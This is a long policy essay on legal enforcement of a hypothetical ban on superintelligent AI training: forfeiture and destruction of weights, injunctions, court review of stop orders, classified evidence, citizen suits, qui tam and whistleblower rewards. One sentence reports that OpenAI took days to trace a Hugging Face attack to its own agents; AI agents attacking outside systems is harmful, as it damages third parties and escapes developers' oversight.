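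Many developers rent their chips or buy them with loans secured on the chips. Federal law protects an innocent owner from forfeiture, such as a cloud company that did not know what its customer was doing, or that did what it reasonably could to stop the customer after finding out. Most lenders would have a similar defense. An AI statute should keep this protection but deny it to a cloud company that ignored obvious signs, such as a customer booking ten times the computing power its license allowed.

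Taking intellectual property is harder to justify. A forfeited patent gives the government the right to stop others from using an invention, but anyone can still read how it works. A forfeited trade secret could give officials the method for building a banned system. The government usually sells forfeited property, so the statute should forbid the sale of banned weights and of any code or research that would help someone reproduce them.

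### Who should hold the weights?

As with an emergency order, one encrypted copy of the weights should survive until the case is over. A guarded national laboratory could store it while the court kept the decryption key, so neither could run the model alone. Lawyers and their experts would examine the copy there under the court's supervision.

An agency that wanted a powerful cyber weapon might ask to keep a forfeited model. The statute should allow the government to keep the model only as evidence or until it is destroyed, and should forbid any agency from copying it or using it for any other purpose. This limit would matter most if the standing ban did not clearly cover the federal government.

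After the final judgment, the laboratory would destroy the storage drives and the court would destroy the key. The company would also have to delete its backups, the copies it saved during training, and any smaller models it had trained on the banned system's answers. The Federal Trade Commission required a similar step in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, which had to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos and confirm the deletion in writing.

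A company's written statement that it kept no copies of a forfeited system is weak proof when one hidden copy could be disastrous. The agency should compare the company's storage and network records with its list of copies, interview the engineers separately, and keep the right to inspect for several years. If the system had only a precursor characteristic, the agency might let the company keep a version saved before the dangerous ability appeared.

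### Stopping the conduct and keeping the company

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can issue a temporary one within hours, without a jury, and punish disobedience as contempt of court. The judge can also impose a daily fine until the company complies.

Congress should write the test for an injunction into the statute. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal labor agency had to meet the usual four-part test for a preliminary injunction, because Congress had not clearly provided a different one. Under that test, the government has to show that it will probably win and that irreparable harm is likely without the order. An AI agency might struggle to prove what a half-trained model would do. The statute could require judges to presume irreparable harm if a developer trains without a license or keeps training past a required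 stop for testing.

A court-appointed monitor can check that the company obeys. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement required the company to pay for a committee of three software experts who could see its source code and question its staff. But the settlement barred the government from using the committee's findings as evidence in court. The findings of an AI company's monitor should be admissible, and the company should need the monitor's written approval before it resumes training.

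The government could also refuse to buy from the company. Under the general contracting rules, agencies can usually bar a company for up to three years, but only to protect the government, not to punish the company. The loss would be small for the largest developers. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and $200 million is half a percent of $40 billion. A contract ban might also deprive the government of a tool it needs, so it works better alongside a license suspension than in place of one.

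A limit on growth would be a better penalty for a company that the government does not want to close. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money. It kept its charter but paid about $3 billion and accepted an outside monitor, and a regulator capped the size of its American retail banks. An AI agency could similarly cap the computing power a developer uses for training at the level it had used before the violation, and lift the cap once the monitor was satisfied. The company could keep serving its customers and paying its debts while its competitors moved ahead.

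## How should courts review the agency's decisions?

A developer that receives an emergency stop order can go to court the same day and ask a judge to block it. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order lasting 14 days, and the government usually cannot appeal one. The run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier examples takes about a week on 100,000 chips. A judge who issued a restraining order only to get time to read the papers could give the developer twice as long as it needs to finish a banned system.

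Barring courts from reviewing the agency's decisions would create a different danger, because an official could halt a company's work for criticizing the president and never have to justify it. Courts might also strike down such a law. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA argued that the courts could not review its firing of an employee who had told it he was gay. The Supreme Court let his constitutional claims go ahead, and warned that a statute barring all review of such claims would raise a serious constitutional question.

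Licensing reduces the first danger because a developer who is refused a license still may not train, even if a judge suspends the refusal. A judge can allow a forbidden training run to proceed only by blocking a stop order, a suspension, a revocation or the license requirement itself. Drafters can therefore keep the review of refusals fairly ordinary and write strict rules for the other cases.

### How nuclear licenses reach the courts

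Congress settled most of these questions for nuclear reactors in the Hobbs Act. Under 28 U.S.C. § 2342, only the federal courts of appeals can set aside or suspend a final licensing order of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This is a channeling clause, a provision that sends legal challenges to a named court and often sets a deadline for filing them. Here the deadline is 60 days. The judges normally work from the Commission's record without hearing new witnesses, and the order stays in force unless they suspend it.

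The Supreme Court applied the Hobbs Act strictly in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a company to store spent reactor fuel in West Texas, and an appeals court threw out the license at the request of the state and a landowner. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the license was lawful, because the Act lets only a "party" to the agency's proceeding sue, and neither challenger had become one. An AI statute that borrowed the word "party" could prevent nearly everyone except the developer from suing, so Congress should use the word only if it wants that result.

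The Act's rule on temporary relief suits reactors better than training runs. To prevent irreparable damage, the court can suspend an order for up to 60 days before holding a hearing on a longer suspension. A reactor takes years to build, so not much changes in 60 days. In the same period, a developer with 10,000 chips could complete 87 percent of the example run.

### One court and a short deadline

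The Hobbs Act lets a challenger choose between its home circuit and the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, but an AI law should name one court. The country has 94 federal district courts, and in some of them a company can predict which judge will get its case. A developer that wants to finish a training run needs an injunction that protects only itself, and judges can still issue those after *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court largely stopped them from issuing injunctions that protect people who have not sued.

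Sending every challenge to a single court does not guarantee a quick ruling. In 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and sent all challenges to the D.C. Circuit. That court took seven months to rule. The Supreme Court decided the case in January 2025, two days before the ban took effect. An AI statute should therefore set a deadline for the court to rule as well as one for the challenger to file.

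If a statute sets no time limit for suing over an agency rule, a challenger usually has six years. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the six years begin when the rule first injures the challenger, so a startup founded in 2040 could challenge a compute threshold set in 2028. A limit of 30 or 60 days from the date the agency issues a rule would settle the rules much sooner. This would be unfair to companies founded after that date, but Congress could let their filing period begin when the rule first applies to them.

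### What the judges examine

Judges should decide from the record the agency had, including whatever the developer submitted. If a developer could bring new experts to court, it would have a reason to withhold them from the agency, and the judge would end up supervising the first serious evaluation of the model.

Officials might leave awkward evidence out of the record. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a dispute over adding a citizenship question to the census, the Supreme Court accepted evidence from outside the record after a strong showing of bad faith, and concluded that the commerce secretary's stated reason was contrived. An AI statute should keep this exception, because outside evidence may be the only way to prove that the agency issued a stop order as punishment.

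Most agency decisions stand unless they are "arbitrary and capricious." A judge applying this test checks whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its decision sensibly, not whether the decision was right. Courts are especially reluctant to overturn technical forecasts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would not leak, because the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science." Courts should be at least as reluctant to overturn the agency's forecast about a half-trained model.

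Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency's interpretation. If the law bans systems that exceed human performance "across most domains," a court will decide what counts as a domain and how many are "most," while the agency will mainly decide what the tests show. A vaguer definition of superintelligence would therefore shift more of the decision from the agency to judges.

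### Stays

A stay suspends an order while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant one, judges normally consider the applicant's chance of winning, the harm it would suffer without a stay, the harm to others, and the public interest. Filing a lawsuit does not usually stay an agency's order, and the statute should restate this rule to prevent argument, though a judge could still grant a stay on request.

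If Congress wants to limit courts' power to pause the agency's orders, the statute should name every kind of pause it covers. Immigration law forbids courts to "enjoin" a deportation without clear and convincing evidence that the deportation is unlawful. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this test did not apply to stays, because Congress had written only "enjoin." An AI statute should name injunctions, stays and the brief "administrative" stays that judges grant to give themselves time to think, since a few days would be enough for a large cluster to finish a training run.

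Congress could forbid temporary relief altogether, as it did for price controls in the Second World War, but a developer whom the agency had stopped by mistake would then have to wait for the case to end. A better approach is to let courts grant a stay under a demanding test and to delay its effect for three days, so the government has time to ask the Supreme Court to block it.

### Going straight to a district court

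Suppose a company's engineering director knows about a stop order, thinks it is unlawful, and lets training continue for four days. Prosecutors charge him with defying the order. His defense depends partly on what he or the company could have done earlier.

In *Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994), a coal company disputed the government's view of who could represent its miners on safety matters and sued in a district court before officials had penalized it. The Supreme Court held that the district court could not hear the case because the mine safety law already provided review by a commission and then by an appeals court. Likewise, the director's company could not sue in district court to argue that the evaluators had misread a test, and the director could not use such a lawsuit to excuse his conduct.

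*Thunder Basin* also gives some protection to someone facing a stop order. The coal company could get full review before it had to pay any penalty. The Court recognized that a law might be unconstitutional if it forced people to choose between obeying a very burdensome order and risking severe punishment, with no chance of review first. A prison term for defying a stop order would make that constitutional objection much stronger, so the statute needs to provide early court review.

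Companies can take some claims to court without first going through the agency's process. When the Federal Trade Commission challenged Axon, the maker of Tasers, over its purchase of a competitor, Axon argued that the Commission's structure was unconstitutional. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let Axon take that claim directly to a district court, because a later appeal could not undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding. An AI developer could do the same if it claimed that the licensing commissioners held office unlawfully.

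Even a good claim of this kind might not help the director. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court refused to treat an agency's actions as void merely because the law had unconstitutionally protected its head from being fired. The director would probably have to show that this protection caused or affected the stop order.

### Challenging the order at a criminal trial

The director would most like to argue to the jury that the order was invalid. A preclusion clause, which bars courts from hearing certain challenges, might block that argument, but only if Congress writes the clause clearly.

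*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) concerned a Federal Communications Commission decision that the law against unwanted advertising faxes did not cover faxes received through an online service. Nobody had overturned that decision under the Hobbs Act in time, but the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a district court in a later enforcement suit could still decide for itself what the law meant. Unlike some environmental laws, the Hobbs Act does not expressly forbid this. The case was civil, but a criminal defendant could use the same reasoning. If the stop order depended on the agency's view that three stages of training count as one run, the director could argue that the agency had misread the statute.

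*Yakus v. United States* (1944) is a fairly strong precedent for an express bar. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, was on trial for selling beef above the wartime maximum price and wanted to argue that the price rule was invalid. The law had given him 60 days to protest to the price administrator and then a right to go to a special court, but he had used neither. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three. Under *Yakus*, the director could lose his defense if his company had ignored a real chance to challenge the order. But the Court left open what would happen to someone still diligently pursuing a challenge when the trial began, and a company that sued on the first day would be in that position.

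A defendant can also argue that the government's document is not the kind of order Congress protected from challenge. In *Adamo Wrecking v. United States* (1978), prosecutors charged a Detroit demolition company with violating a federal "emission standard" for asbestos. The Clean Air Act barred the company from contesting a standard's validity at trial, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that it could still argue that a rule on how to demolish buildings was not an emission standard. The director could similarly argue that an informal letter from a junior official is not a stop order. Congress can limit this defense by listing what a stop order must contain and who must sign it.

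The strongest protection for defendants comes from *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987). The government had deported two men after a group hearing in which the immigration judge did not properly explain their rights, and they gave up their appeals without understanding them. When they returned, prosecutors relied on the deportation order to charge them with illegal reentry. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that if an agency's order is a critical part of a crime, the defendant must have had some meaningful chance of court review. It distinguished *Yakus* mainly because the meat dealer had that chance. If neither the company nor the director could have challenged the order in court, the director could contest it at his trial even if the statute barred him from doing so.

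It is less clear whether the director needs his own chance to challenge the order. In *United States v. Afshari* (2005), a federal appeals court upheld a rule that people charged with funding a foreign terrorist group cannot contest the government's listing of the group, even though only the group can appeal it. By the same logic, the company's right to sue might be enough to bind its director. It would be safer and fairer to let anyone who could go to prison for violating a stop order challenge it too.

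### The review clauses in the bills

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed review clause. It sends challenges to the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. Filing suit does not stay an order, and the court can set aside a final order only if the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The loser has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Anyone who willfully violates an order faces up to 10 years in prison, and civil penalties can reach $10 million a day.

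Judicial review is weakest for provisional orders, which can last 45 days. Apart from certain constitutional claims, no court can review one until the Secretary of Commerce issues a final order, which never happens if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 lasted 18 days. A provisional order of that length could expire without a judge examining the evidence for it, yet an employee who broke it could go to prison. *Mendoza-Lopez* would probably give that employee a defense, which would make the order harder to enforce.

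The exception for constitutional claims also has problems. It covers claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A company that accused the Secretary of punishing it for its political speech might have to wait for a final order, because it would be challenging one misuse of the power rather than the power itself. Claims that do qualify also seem to escape the single-court rule, which would let a developer file them in a friendlier district.

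The bill also bars anyone from reexamining a final order "in an action under subsection (m)," its enforcement subsection. That subsection includes the crime, but it uses the word "action" only for civil suits. Courts tend to resolve such ambiguities in favor of criminal defendants, so the bar might not apply in a prosecution.

The other two proposals appear to leave review to general law. Court review does not appear in the Center for AI Policy's list of key policies in its 2024 model act or in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill. Without a special clause, the Administrative Procedure Act would let a developer sue in its home district, usually within six years, and ask for an ordinary stay. One judge in San Francisco could then suspend an order enforcing the Sanders–Casar pause against a local company. The 2024 act has the same weakness, and its two-month halt could end before an ordinary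 lawsuit did.

### Should a judge act before the agency does?

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. The bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would have let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could have challenged a block in federal court. The negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whether a block would take effect before a judge ruled.

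Anthropic proposed a larger role for the court in a draft bill that became public in October. Only the Commerce Department could seek a model's suspension, and it would have to ask a judge of the Washington district court. The judge could order this only for an imminent risk on the scale that the FRONTIER Act requires. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticizes these conditions as too narrow. Anthropic, which the law would regulate, called its proposals "sensible policies."

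Requiring a judge's order first would make political abuse much harder and the order easier to enforce. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and other marchers for disobeying a court injunction. The Court refused to consider whether the injunction was valid because the marchers had not challenged it in court before marching. An executive who defied a judge's order to stop training would face the same rule.

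Requiring a judge's approval first would delay a stop order, because the government would have to prepare its evidence, find a judge and persuade them, perhaps while the run was in its last two days. Wiretap law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve foreign intelligence surveillance immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. A stop order should likewise take effect immediately, and the developer should be able to challenge it right away. A developer that accepts the order would not need to go to court.

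On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate negotiators disagreed about how far to go, although their bill was still the most likely to advance that year. Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, then released her own plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

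The negotiators appear not to have published a bill before Democrats won the Senate in November. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the agenda in January, so any new version will probably start from Democratic drafts. It may also start in a different committee. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction.

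### Classified evidence

Some of the best evidence for a stop order will be secret, such as a national laboratory's tests of whether a model can help design a warhead. Federal judges can read classified material without a security clearance, but the developer's lawyers need one.

Existing law sometimes lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. The statute on foreign terrorist groups does this, and courts have accepted it. But the developer must have a fair chance to answer the unclassified evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The law barred review of his decision, but the court still held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it.

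Judges also dislike deciding a case on evidence one side has never seen. In the TikTok litigation, the government filed classified material, but the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both ruled for the government without relying on that material. An AI agency should expect the same reluctance and build as much of its case as it can on evidence the developer can examine.

The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" at the hearing on a provisional order, with no exception for classified information. The Secretary would have to arrange clearances within days or stop relying on that information. A better rule would give the developer an unclassified summary and let lawyers with clearances see the rest.

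A criminal trial is harder, because prosecutors cannot show a jury evidence that the defendant may not see. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can approve a summary or substitute for the classified evidence. If that would be unfair and the government still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge. Congress can avoid most of this problem by defining the crime as violating an order the defendant knew about, so that the jury would not need to see the secret tests.

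### An illustrative clause

The following wording is illustrative and does not come from any bill. It assumes that a commission runs the licensing system.

> (a) Only the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit may review a rule or order of the Commission. Any person bound by the rule or order may petition within 30 days after receiving the order, or after the rule first applies to that person. The petition may raise any claim, including a constitutional one. (b) An emergency stop order takes effect on receipt and is reviewable at once. The court shall decide a petition against it within 14 days. (c) The court shall decide on the Commission's record, and shall set aside a rule or order that is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise contrary to law. (d) A petition does not suspend a rule or order. No court may stay or enjoin one, even briefly, unless it finds after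 hearing both sides that the petitioner will probably win and that the activity will not produce a prohibited system. A stay or injunction takes effect 72 hours after the court grants it. (e) In a civil or criminal case for violating a rule or order, no court may reconsider the validity of that rule or order unless the defendant had no fair opportunity to petition. (f) The Commission may show classified evidence to the court alone if it gives the petitioner an unclassified summary and gives the evidence itself to the petitioner's cleared counsel.

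- **"Only the United States Court of Appeals"** prevents a developer from shopping for a judge and removes one level of appeal. Three judges would normally hear the case.
- **"Any person bound by it"** lets an engineer or a cloud company challenge an order that could send them to prison. It leaves out competitors and the general public.
- **"After the rule first applies to that person"** protects a company founded after the agency made the rule.
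- **"Including a claim under the Constitution"** answers *Axon*. The statutes in that case did not mention structural claims, so Congress can probably send such claims to a particular court if it does so expressly.
- **"Reviewable at once"** closes the 45-day gap in the FRONTIER Act. If the court misses its own 14-day deadline, the order stays in force until it expires or the court sets it aside.
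- **"On the Commission's record"** keeps new experts out of court. The ordinary exception for bad faith would still apply, because the clause does nothing to remove it.
- **"Stay or enjoin one, even briefly"** avoids the gap in *Nken* and covers administrative stays.
- **"Will not produce a prohibited system"** makes the developer bear the risk of uncertainty during the case. A developer stopped over a late report could often meet this test, while one whose model was close to the banned level usually could not.
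- **"Civil or criminal case"** supplies the express bar that was missing in *McLaughlin*. A defendant could still argue, as in *Adamo Wrecking*, that a document was not a stop order.
- **"No fair opportunity to petition"** follows *Mendoza-Lopez*. It would protect an employee whose company hid the order's details from her until the deadline had passed, but not the director, who knew about the order and could have gone to court.
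- **"Cleared counsel"** gives the developer someone who can test the secret evidence. The government would have to process clearances quickly, and a company near the frontier would be wise to have a cleared lawyer before it needed one.

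## Would citizen suits and whistleblower rewards help enforcement?

Courts can review a stop order only after the agency issues one, and the agency may not know about a forbidden training run or may not want to act. From outside, an illegal run can look like ordinary data center use. The engineers who started it would know what it was, and the people testing the model might too. A statute can encourage them to tell the agency and let private citizens sue if the agency does nothing.

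A small increase in employees' willingness to report could greatly raise the chance that someone reports an illegal run. Suppose 40 people know that a run is illegal, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. If each person's chance rises to 3 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 percent. For the company in the earlier example, which would gain $1 billion from an illegal run, the fine needed to deter it would fall from about $3 billion to $1.4 billion. The real gain would probably be smaller, because colleagues share the same managers and hopes for the company, so their decisions are not independent.

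Insiders also cannot report what they have not noticed, and OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

### Citizen suits under the Clean Air Act

In a citizen suit, a private person enforces a public law against a violator or an inactive agency. The Clean Air Act has allowed citizen suits since 1970. Anyone may sue a company that is breaking an emission limit, or sue the head of the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to do something the Act requires. The citizen must first give 60 days' notice, so that the company can comply or the government can take over. A citizen cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the company in court over the same violation. Penalties go mainly to the government, though the court can make the losing side pay the citizen's legal costs.

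At least one AI company has already been threatened with a citizen suit. In June 2025, the NAACP notified xAI that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines at the company's Memphis data center, which the NAACP said were running without the required air permits.

A 60-day wait between notice and suit would make citizen suits useless against a large training run, which might last only a week. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue immediately after giving notice in some cases, including certain violations involving hazardous pollutants. An AI statute could allow the same whenever a training run is under way.

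A citizen-suit provision modeled on the Clean Air Act might not reach a developer that completed one illegal training run and stopped, because that act allows suits over past violations only if there is evidence that the company repeated them. Congress could avoid this by making it a continuing violation to keep or use the resulting model.

Suits against the agency would have a narrower use. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections, and it refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A citizen could therefore force an AI agency to carry out a required annual review of the compute threshold, but not to issue a stop order that the statute only permits. Congress could add a duty that courts can enforce, such as inspecting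 a site within 48 hours of a sworn report from someone who works there.

### Who could sue over a training run?

Even if the statute lets "any person" sue, the Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to have standing. The plaintiff must show that they have suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy or prevent it.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservation groups challenged a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from part of the Endangered Species Act. Two of their members had visited the habitats of threatened animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but had no definite plans. The Supreme Court held that the groups lacked standing to sue because neither member faced an imminent injury. It also held that Congress cannot create standing just by giving everyone a right to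 see the government follow the law.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company had discharged too much mercury into a South Carolina river. The trial judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the environment, but nearby residents had stopped fishing and swimming there because they were worried. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to allow the suit, because their concern was reasonable and had changed how they used the river.

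The Supreme Court was stricter in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court allowed damages for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses, but not for the other 6,332, who had only faced a risk of that. It added that a person facing a future harm may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial."

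Suppose a teacher in Ohio sues to stop an unlicensed training run that might produce a superintelligent system. After *TransUnion*, she could not get damages for the risk alone, but she might get an injunction. The company's objection that everyone on Earth faces the same danger would be fairly weak, since the Supreme Court has accepted widely shared injuries if they are concrete. She would also have to prove that the danger was real and close, which is much harder.

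A plaintiff might not need to show that the danger is very likely. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer, based on evidence that the rule gave each person about a one in 200,000 lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would be a far larger risk. But the cancer estimate relied on established science, and no similar method exists for estimating the risk from a training run. A judge who thought the teacher's figure was a guess would dismiss her case.

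People with ordinary injuries would have a better chance of establishing standing to sue. A neighbor of the data center could complain about its noise and exhaust, and a licensed competitor could show that it had lost customers. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned nuclear plants had standing partly because the plants would warm the lakes they used, even though their case was about compensation for a nuclear accident. It would be odd for enforcement of a safety law to depend on whether someone lives near the data center.

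State attorneys general would be more reliable plaintiffs than private parties, because a state can sue a private company to protect its residents' health and safety. The FRONTIER Act already gives them a role in enforcement. They also have investigators, and voters can remove most of them if they misuse the power. A competitor would have less to deter it from suing just to delay a rival.

### Petitions in nuclear law

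Nuclear law leaves enforcement to the government. Anyone can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to suspend a license or take other action, and the Commission must explain a refusal in writing. But the Atomic Energy Act does not let private citizens sue a reactor operator for breaking the Commission's rules, and courts have usually treated the Commission's refusals as unreviewable under *Heckler*. The Commission's inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed over the previous four fiscal years.

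A petition is still useful because it costs little and puts a warning on the record. An AI statute could require the agency to answer publicly within five days and let the petitioner sue only if it failed to answer. Hostile officials could still deny the petition, but they would have to give their reasons in a signed answer.

### Suing in the government's name

In a qui tam suit, a private person sues in the government's name for a share of the recovery. The best-known law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The person who sues, called a relator, can do so without having been personally injured. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court reasoned that the government had in effect assigned the relator part of its own claim.

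The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates. The government can then take over the case or let the relator continue alone. According to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025), a successful relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the government takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. Mondaq's *Previewing Appellate Arguments On Whether The False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions*, which argues against such suits, reports that relators filed 15,246 of the 21,480 cases brought between the 1986 amendments and September 2022, or 71 percent.

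The False Claims Act would not cover most illegal training runs, because training a model without a license does not take money from the government. It might apply if a company won a federal contract by falsely certifying that it obeyed the licensing law. To cover other cases, Congress would have to write a new qui tam provision that let private parties sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the licensing penalties.

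The new provision could be challenged as unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies in 2019 for allegedly submitting false diagnosis codes to Medicare. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the case, holding that a relator, a private person who sues on the government's behalf, is a federal officer whom the president must appoint. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on September 1, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. It held that a relator does not hold a continuing office, because the role lasts for a single case, pays at most once and belongs to one person.

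The decision left the trial judge to consider two other arguments, that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone and that the president cannot properly supervise relators. *Trump v. Slaughter* may help the companies, because the Supreme Court treated suing on behalf of the United States as an executive power. Three justices had already shown interest in the question in 2023, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The firm also notes that two Fifth Circuit judges want to revisit that court's approval of qui tam suits, and that a challenge to a $1.64 billion award in the Third Circuit has gone to mediation. In November, the Eleventh Circuit sent another suit back to a lower court because of *Zafirov*, according to Minsky's *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling* (2026).

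Qui tam suits would also do little if an administration did not want to enforce the law. Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company running some of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, brought a qui tam suit questioning the trials' integrity. The government initially declined to join the suit but later had it dismissed, partly because it conflicted with public health policy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 13 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (2026). A president who called AI danger a hoax could end a relator's case in the same way. Congress could limit that power, but doing so would strengthen the argument that relators escape the president's supervision. A licensing law could include a qui tam provision as an extra, but it should also include a clause keeping the rest of the law in force if the courts strike that provision down.

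### Protection for employees who report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would bar employers from punishing people who work on AI for reporting concerns. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties, including Hawley. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay.

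The bill protects people who report lawbreaking, a security weakness, or a company's failure to deal properly with a substantial and specific danger to the public. Covering more than lawbreaking matters for superintelligence because an engineer may see that a model is becoming dangerous before anyone breaks a rule.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but warn that it could fail to protect evaluators contracted to test a developer's models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. The first gap is more serious for a licensing system because outside evaluators would often be the first to see a bad test result. An evaluator could also lose future contracts without anyone being fired, so the statute should treat dropping an evaluator because of a report as retaliation.

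California's SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, already protects some whistleblowers. Developers may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

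Nuclear workers have had broader federal protection since 1978, under what is now 42 U.S.C. § 5851. The law covers employees of license holders and their contractors, whatever their job. An employee punished after making a report has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. An AI statute should copy both rules, since a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss an employee.

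An AI statute should also avoid the short filing deadline in the early nuclear law, which gave whistleblowers only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant, lost her job in 1984 after complaining that co-workers had not cleaned up radioactive material. The Labor Department rejected her retaliation complaint because she had missed the deadline. The Supreme Court later let her sue under state law, and in 1992 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days.

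### How much should the government pay?

Protection against retaliation only limits an employee's losses. A reward can make reporting worthwhile for someone who expects to lose friends and a career even if they legally get their job back.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has run the largest modern test of whistleblower rewards. Under a 2010 law, it pays whistleblowers who voluntarily supply original information 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person in 2023. If an AI statute used the same percentages, a $365 million penalty, the S. 2938 minimum for a year-long violation, would earn the whistleblower $36.5 million to $109.5 million.

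Research suggests, but does not prove, that rewards work. In a 2010 study of 216 large corporate fraud cases, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where qui tam rewards are common because the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily employees can see false billing. In 2022, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the deterrent effect of the SEC whistleblower program reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at the companies it affected most. Neither study tested whether engineers would report a dangerous AI system, and some might do so without a reward.

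The SEC's formula has two faults when applied to a superintelligence ban. If an engineer warns the agency the day before an illegal run and the agency prevents it, there may be no penalty and therefore no award. With a fine of $1 million a day, each day an employee waits also adds at least $100,000 to her award. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but it would be better not to create an incentive to wait.

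A 1955 law on nuclear weapons avoids both faults. It offers up to $500,000 for original information about the illegal manufacture or import of an atomic weapon, including attempts, and the payment does not depend on a fine. An AI statute could pay a fixed sum, perhaps $10 million, for a tip that stops a banned system before anyone builds it, and less for an early warning about an unlicensed training run. Earlier fines and license fees could fund these rewards. The agency could still pay a percentage of the fine in cases about false records, where speed matters less.

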